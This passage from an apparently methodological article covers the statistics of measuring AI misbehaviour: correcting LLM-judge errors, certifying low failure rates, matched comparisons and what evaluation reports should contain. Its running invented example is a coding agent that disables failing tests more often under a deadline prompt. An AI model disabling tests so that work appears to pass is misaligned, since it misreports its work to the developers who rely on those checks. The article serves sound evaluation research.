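Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of runs that both a person and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

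Var(p) = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-failures and failures in the calibration set. The formula assumes independent runs.

If the calibration set contains 100 non-failures and 50 failures, Lee and colleagues' interval is 0% to 5.1% for variant A and 4.5% to 18.9% for variant B. Their method adds a few imaginary observations, as the Agresti-Coull interval does. The Wilson intervals for the uncorrected rates were 0.7% to 5.7% for A and 7.7% to 18.2% for B.

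For variant A, the 100 labelled non-failures contribute more uncertainty than the 150 runs of the agent, and more runs would not reduce that uncertainty. Labelling 500 non-failures instead of 100 would lower the standard error from 2.1 to 1.5 points, while labelling more failures would make almost no difference. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then labelling more failures or more non-failures, depending on which would shorten the interval most.

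The difference between prompts is less affected if the judge has the same error rates under both, because an error in the estimated specificity then shifts both corrected rates by nearly the same amount. The corrected difference is 11.4 points, with a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 points for the uncorrected difference.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after a change to the model. This is true for a test of whether two failure rates are equal, because equal true rates produce equal observed rates. But the biases can still distort the measured size of a real difference. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by J, so a judge with a J of 0.5 would make the gap look half as large as it is.

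### When the judge errs more under one prompt

A judge may be less accurate under one prompt or temperature than another. For example, deadline pressure might make the agent write terse notes that the judge misreads as admissions of cheating. If the judge wrongly flagged 12% of clean runs under variant B and 2% under variant A, we would expect exactly the invented results even if the agent never disabled a test. Checking the judge only on runs from variant A would not reveal the problem.

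Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's judgments made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' accuracy estimates with the same judge error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

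Measuring J separately for each model would have given a warning here, but it would not always do so. On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied, and the difference between their J values was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler had the best results with PPI++, using human labels for each model's own answers. PPI++ starts with the average human label and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the test set and its average on the labelled answers. When the judge is poor, the fraction approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, the PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points.

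One model's outputs under two prompts will often be more alike than the outputs of two different models, so the problem may be milder in prompt comparisons. The evaluator should still label some runs from every variant and temperature. If the outcome can be judged without seeing the prompt, hiding the prompt from the judge also helps, because a mention of a deadline then can't influence the verdict.

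### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes the evaluator needs to show that a failure rate is below a fixed tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this that uses a few human labels and many judge labels. The null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at or above the tolerance, so the model passes only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis.

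With a tolerance of 5% and the judge described above, an agent exactly at the tolerance would have 2% + 0.88 × 5% = 6.4% of its runs flagged. The test sets its cutoff 1.645 standard errors below this rate, and the standard error includes the uncertainty about the judge. With 10,000 judged runs and the same calibration set, the agent passes if the judge flags fewer than 4.1% of its runs. An agent would need a true failure rate of about 2.4% to pass half the time. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 4.5% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap".

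They also derived a condition for when the judge is worth using. For a tolerance of 5%, a true failure rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.5% of clean runs. Otherwise, testing the human labels alone is more powerful, even with unlimited judge labels. The judge in our example has a specificity of 98%, so it wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, which is too many.

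The main simulation by Feng and colleagues used a tolerance of 25% and 100 human labels. Failures in safety testing are usually much rarer. At a 2% failure rate, 100 randomly chosen runs would include only about two failures, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may become inaccurate when failures are rare. In their experiments, methods from the same family as PPI++ were typically more powerful than their test, but they prefer their test because it provides information about the judge.

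### Raw rates and matched differences

Even with accurate labels, a failure rate may not measure the behaviour it seems to. In Ashrafi and Daneshjou's study, Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed the drug in 81.4% of the cases where the alteration made the tumour resistant to it, counting both "consider" and "strongly recommend" as endorsements. It also endorsed the drug in 82.3% of the control cases, where the alteration made the tumour sensitive to it, so the model endorsed most proposals whatever the alteration.

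Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore subtract the endorsement rate for resistance cases from the rate for control cases with the same strength of evidence. A stricter version also matches cases by gene. They tested three OpenAI models with three wordings of the same question:

| Model | Endorsement of resistance cases | Matched difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3%, 32.7%, 30.1% | 26.4, 28.3, 32.3 |
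| GPT-4o | 54.2%, 61.2%, 51.9% | 18.5, 15.6, 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4%, 77.2%, 72.1% | 10.8, 10.4, 10.9 |

The matched difference was positive for every wording, and the models always ranked in the same order. However, the size of the difference was steady only for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4.1 it varied by 5.9 points across wordings, slightly more than the raw rate did. Ashrafi and Daneshjou cite stability as an argument for matching, but the better reason is that matching separates models whose answers depend on the alteration from models that agree with everything.

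They also ran four models three times at temperature 1. For each model, the overall endorsement rate in resistance cases varied by at most 4.8 points between runs, but all three answers agreed in only 75.6% to 88.8% of the cases. GPT-4o's answers agreed least often on individual cases, yet its overall rate moved by only one point because the changes cancelled out. A stable failure rate therefore does not guarantee that a single run will give a reliable answer about a particular patient.

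The endorsement rate also differed between databases. GPT-4.1 endorsed 35.3% of resistance cases from CIViC but only 4.8% of those from OncoKB, though the OncoKB figure is just one case in 21. Some database entries were misleading because they described resistance that arises only under certain conditions. For example, a simple extraction would have marked the drug ponatinib as wrong for a mutation that it treats. Removing such entries reduced one source's resistance cases from 226 to 113.

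For the coding agent, a matched control would be a set of tasks where the test is wrong and the right solution is to change it. An agent that changes tests equally often in both sets isn't telling the two situations apart.

### The average, the worst variant and the rate in use

An evaluator could report three different failure rates for the agent from the invented data. The average over both variants is 7%, but only because the evaluator ran them equally often. On the worse variant, the agent fails in 12% of runs. The rate expected in use depends on how often users set deadlines. If 5% of real tasks come with deadline pressure, the expected rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12%, or 2.5%.

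Over 10,000 tasks, these rates would mean 700, 1,200 and 250 disabled tests. The rate in use is the right one for estimating total harm if the test items also resemble real tasks. The worst variant matters more when users can choose the prompt and some want the agent to misbehave. When there are many variants, the evaluator should estimate the worst variant's rate from fresh runs to avoid the exaggeration described in the previous section. If nobody knows how common deadlines are, a report can give the expected rate for several plausible frequencies.

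### What to include in a report

Official guidance on reporting is recent. The US standards institute, NIST, accepted comments on its draft guidance for benchmark evaluations until March 2026. Its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to score every condition by the same criteria and to check automated scoring against human judgements. But it does not cover how to interpret results, or evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most measurements of misconduct are evaluations of this second kind.

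A report on failure rates should contain:

- the number of failures and runs in every cell
- the number of items and repeats, with failure counts for each item
- the exact text of every prompt
- the model's version and the dates of the runs, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name
- the temperature, reasoning setting, token and step limits, and any other sampling settings
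- the judge's version and instructions, with its sensitivity and specificity in each condition and the number of human labels behind them
- the number of excluded or doubtful runs in each cell, the reasons, and the failure rate with and without them
- the comparison planned in advance, and any changes made after seeing results
- the size of the effect with an interval, and whether the interval applies only to the tested items or to similar items as well
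- the number of statistical tests run, including those that found nothing

Ashrafi and Daneshjou's release is a good example to follow. It includes every prompt, the raw outputs, the failed calls, and the 949 database entries flagged by their exclusion rules, each labelled with the rule that flagged it. They also disclose that they chose the matched difference after seeing the results of their planned analysis, which was significant for only three of nine models, and they call the new measure exploratory.

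*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that automates much of the calculation. The library works from a table with one row per item, model and repeated run, and can read the output of two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Its six functions compute intervals for single rates, compare two models, compare many models with a Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, resample whole clusters, plan sample sizes, and write the result as a sentence. An evaluator could compare prompts by entering each variant as a separate model.

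Chandrahas checked the library's results against established software and exact enumeration. As a demonstration, he compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. He had only the overall scores, so he could not pair the models' answers by question.

Using the library still requires judgement. Given the average results for our ten items, it would return both the sign-flip p-value of 0.0625 and a bootstrap interval that excludes zero. An evaluator who didn't know about the bootstrap's weakness with few items might report only the interval. The library also has no function for correcting judge errors or testing for a trend with temperature.

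### The same experiment written up twice

Here is a misleading summary of the invented experiment:

> Deadline pressure makes the agent six times more likely to fail (300 runs, p < 0.001).

The numbers in it are correct. A proper summary, with further invented details about how the evaluator ran the experiment, might read:

> A coding agent (version 2.1, tested on 1 and 2 September 2026) attempted ten repair tasks. It disabled a failing test in 18 of 150 runs (12%) under a prompt with a deadline and in 3 of 150 (2%) under a neutral prompt. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 19.1 for tasks of this kind (planned paired t-test across tasks, p = 0.034). A planned sign-flip test, which does not assume a normal distribution, gives p = 0.0625. These were the only statistical tests. Two tasks account for 15 of the 21 failures, and five tasks had none. Each task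 ran five times per prompt at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), in interleaved order. The totals include every run, and none reached the step limit. A reviewer who could not see the prompts read all 300 transcripts and agreed with every label from the automated judge. The experiment used only one wording of each prompt. The appendix contains both prompts, all settings, and the counts for every task, prompt and temperature.

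The proper version gives the two counts and their difference instead of "six times". The neutral prompt produced only three failures, so one more would have lowered the ratio to 4.5 and one fewer would have raised it to 9. The ratio also doesn't show how low the starting rate was, since a rise from 0.02% to 0.12% would be sixfold too.

The p-value below 0.001 was calculated without accounting for repeated tasks, so the evaluator replaces it with p-values from two tests across the ten tasks. Reporting both new p-values shows that the evidence is moderate and depends on the assumptions. Listing the tests shows that the evaluator didn't select these two from a larger number. The failures are concentrated in two tasks, so readers can look there for the cause.

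The revision replaces "fail" with "disabled a failing test" so that readers can decide how serious the behaviour is. It also replaces "deadline pressure" with "a prompt with a deadline", because the experiment tested only one wording. Reviewing the transcripts matters because three false alarms by the judge could have accounted for every failure under the neutral prompt. The temperatures, version and dates allow someone else to repeat the experiment.
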